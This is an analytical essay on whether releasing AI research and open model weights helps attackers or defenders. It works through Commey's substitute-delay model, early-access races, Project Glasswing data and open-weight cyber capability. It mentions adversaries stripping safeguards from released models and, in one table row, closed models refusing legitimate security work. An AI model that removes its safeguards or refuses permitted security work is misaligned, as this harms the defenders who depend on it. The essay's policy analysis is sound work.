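Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing an insight mainly helps capable groups that narrowly missed it, while publishing code helps less skilled groups and publishing weights helps people who can't afford to train a model. Cottier's study of GPT-3 fits this pattern, since the published training details mostly helped developers just behind the leaders.

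Many AI researchers had borrowed their arguments about publication from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually publish it after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe think this works because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and spreads over the internet. Misuse of AI is often harder to fix. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch will stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detectors offer limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse, on balance, in a significant share of cases.

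Software patches should make hacking with AI easier to defend against, but they protect only the users who have installed them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 analyzed patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Added risk, compared with what?

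Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for focusing on marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models or older tools such as web search. A full assessment identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then estimates the marginal risk, how easily defences could adapt, and how uncertain these findings are. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete by this standard.

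Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The hacking verdict was reasonable in 2024 but has aged badly, as the Firefox test suggests. In October 2026, after a wave of serious vulnerabilities, Nathan Lambert publicly reconsidered his own view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

Choosing a baseline is difficult. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not excuse a publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, because everyone could say so. Suppose five developers in turn each release a slightly better model than the last. No single release adds much risk, but the five together might add a lot. A developer deciding about one model can reasonably take the other four as given, but a lawmaker can't, because a law that binds all five developers changes which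 models are available.

### Waiting for a substitute

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) replaces the question of whether people would get a capability anyway with how long they would wait for it. If a developer withholds a model's weights, others can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a competitor's release. Withholding delays only those who have not yet found a substitute. The analysis starts with a finished model, so it leaves out any effect on the incentive to build one.

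Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate. The chance of having one by time *t* is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*), so the chance of still lacking one is e^(−rate × *t*). If the model is worth *q* to a group, releasing it adds

*q* × e^(−rate × *t*)

to that group's expected capability at time *t*. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals have a rate of 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of 1.05 years. Defenders, many of them small organisations, have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. Opportunistic misusers, who would never go looking for a substitute, have a rate of about zero.

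| Time since release | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | *q* |
| 3 years | 0.06*q* | 0.12*q* | *q* |

Withholding therefore takes more capability from defenders than from the adversaries it is aimed at. But the table assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone. Commey's baseline sets *q* at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more to adversaries for about the first seven months, and the gap after one year is narrower than in the table, with 0.43 added to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82*q* to adversaries after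 a year and 0.22*q* to defenders.

Release can do more harm than good even when defenders gain more capability. Suppose a full *q* would let defenders prevent 10 units of damage, sophisticated adversaries cause 6, and opportunists cause 2. After one year, release prevents 5.0 units and causes 2.3 + 2 = 4.3, so it is worthwhile. If opportunists would cause 3 units instead of 2, the total harm is 5.3, which exceeds the damage prevented.

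### Four release policies

Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. Each policy is best for some input values, and the last column shows how often each was best across 2,048 combinations of those values.

| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Share of combinations won |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights and control access | Severe opportunistic misuse, slow adversaries | 18.3% |
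| Give selected defenders early access, then release with safeguards | Fairly high opportunistic misuse | 31.3% |
| Release immediately with safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse | 43.6% |
| Release immediately with few restrictions | Very low opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |

Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove safeguards, but safeguards can still be worthwhile. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI model 13% less useful to defenders.

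The shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The speed of adversaries matters less than the paper's title suggests. Controlled access wins 25.3% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the lowest values for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the highest.

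### When a head start works

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In the baseline, μ is 2.5 a year, which means an average wait of about five months. A three-month period succeeds 42% of the time, six months 60% and a year 70%. No period, however long, succeeds more than 72% of the time, because some adversaries will always be quicker. Commey's best period in the baseline is still 1.72 years. The months beyond the first year hardly improve the odds of winning the race, so they must be worthwhile mainly because they postpone misuse.

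In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model the race between attacker and defender. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. If each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with probability *p*, the step takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The table uses their estimates of *p* for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

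| Who has the newer model | Attack ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model increases the attacker's lead, because the defender has more steps to complete, but giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best early-access period is about 168 days. However, they took their estimates of *p* from five copies of GPT-5.1 playing different security experts, and they assumed that attackers stay one model behind until the public release. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so some attackers would probably catch up before the 168 days ended.

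Anthropic tried early access with Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, which gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American organisations so that they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of them with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, each disclosing about 36 more a month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Compared with large non-Chinese companies, the increase was only about 40%, though that comparison had to stop in May, when the effect was still growing.

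The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Much of this fall could be due to the increase in disclosures. If an organisation discloses 2.2 times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls to 0.64%. Mosk found no change in the number exploited relative to large non-Chinese companies. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that early access reduced attacks. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the patches.

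Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fared worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the record covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, not what partners fix in their own products. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and some were not real problems. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. Still, a single deployment rate of 2.5 a year does not reflect the large difference between a company with a security department and a project run by volunteers.

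### Testing the assumptions

A constant rate means that someone who has searched for 11 months is no closer to a substitute than on the first day. In reality, many people get one on the same date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model was the first open-weight one to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. For anyone who relied on open weights, withholding the weights of Mythos 5 preserved all of *q* for about five months and none of it afterward. A constant rate with the same five-month average would give 0.55*q* after three months, which is too little, and 0.09*q* after a year, which is too much.

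Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, although one open-weight release can serve both. With this assumption, the baseline rates imply a 30% chance that after one year an adversary has the capability and a defender does not. If shared releases account for 0.60 of each group's rate, the chance falls to 15%. The figures of 0.39*q* and 0.50*q* stay the same, because each depends on only one group. But in the comparison of policies, harm grows more than proportionally with the adversaries' advantage, so assuming independence makes controlled access look worse than it should.

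In the model, a group either has the capability or lacks it. But Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models on a test of building attacks, so an attacker who already has K3 holds part of *q*, and releasing a better model adds only the rest. A group also needs hardware to use the weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. Commey tests delays of up to nine months between release and use. With such delays, immediate release with safeguards beats early access only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

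Nobody can recall released weights, and Commey models the resulting loss as a one-off 0.38 for a release with safeguards. In the baseline, the 1.72-year period of early access scores only 0.045 higher than immediate release. Lowering the one-off loss to about 0.28 would eliminate that difference, and there is no evidence for preferring either value. The loss should also depend on what others have released, since much of it has already happened if an equally capable model is public.

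### What researchers have measured

Measured lags can replace some of the invented rates. If we treat Barry's lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as an average wait, the rate is about 1.85 a year instead of 0.95. Release then adds only 0.16*q* to sophisticated adversaries after a year, and the chance that a one-year head start works falls from 70% to 57%. But these lags exist because some developers keep publishing weights, so a lawmaker can't use them to predict how long the wait would be if those developers had to stop.

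Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured. For some of them there is at least partial evidence.

| Input | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated adversaries take to get a substitute | Lags suggest an upper limit, since theft or distillation may be faster |
| How long defenders take to get one they can legally use, and the cost | Lags suggest a lower limit for those who rely on open weights, since they also need chips and staff |
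| How long it takes to turn access into working protection | Mosk's data on fixes by large vendors, but not on installation by users |
| How many attackers only a public release would enable, and the harm they would do | None |
| How much extra protection comes from having many defenders, and whether attack or defence is cheaper | Very little |
| How often closed models refuse legitimate security work, and how quickly providers make exceptions | A few incidents, such as Hugging Face's |

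The missing figure for opportunistic attackers is the most serious gap, because the ranking of policies depends so heavily on it. Police and security companies could look for these attackers by counting attacks from people with no earlier record, before and after an open-weight release, but some of these newcomers might be using a closed model with weak safeguards.
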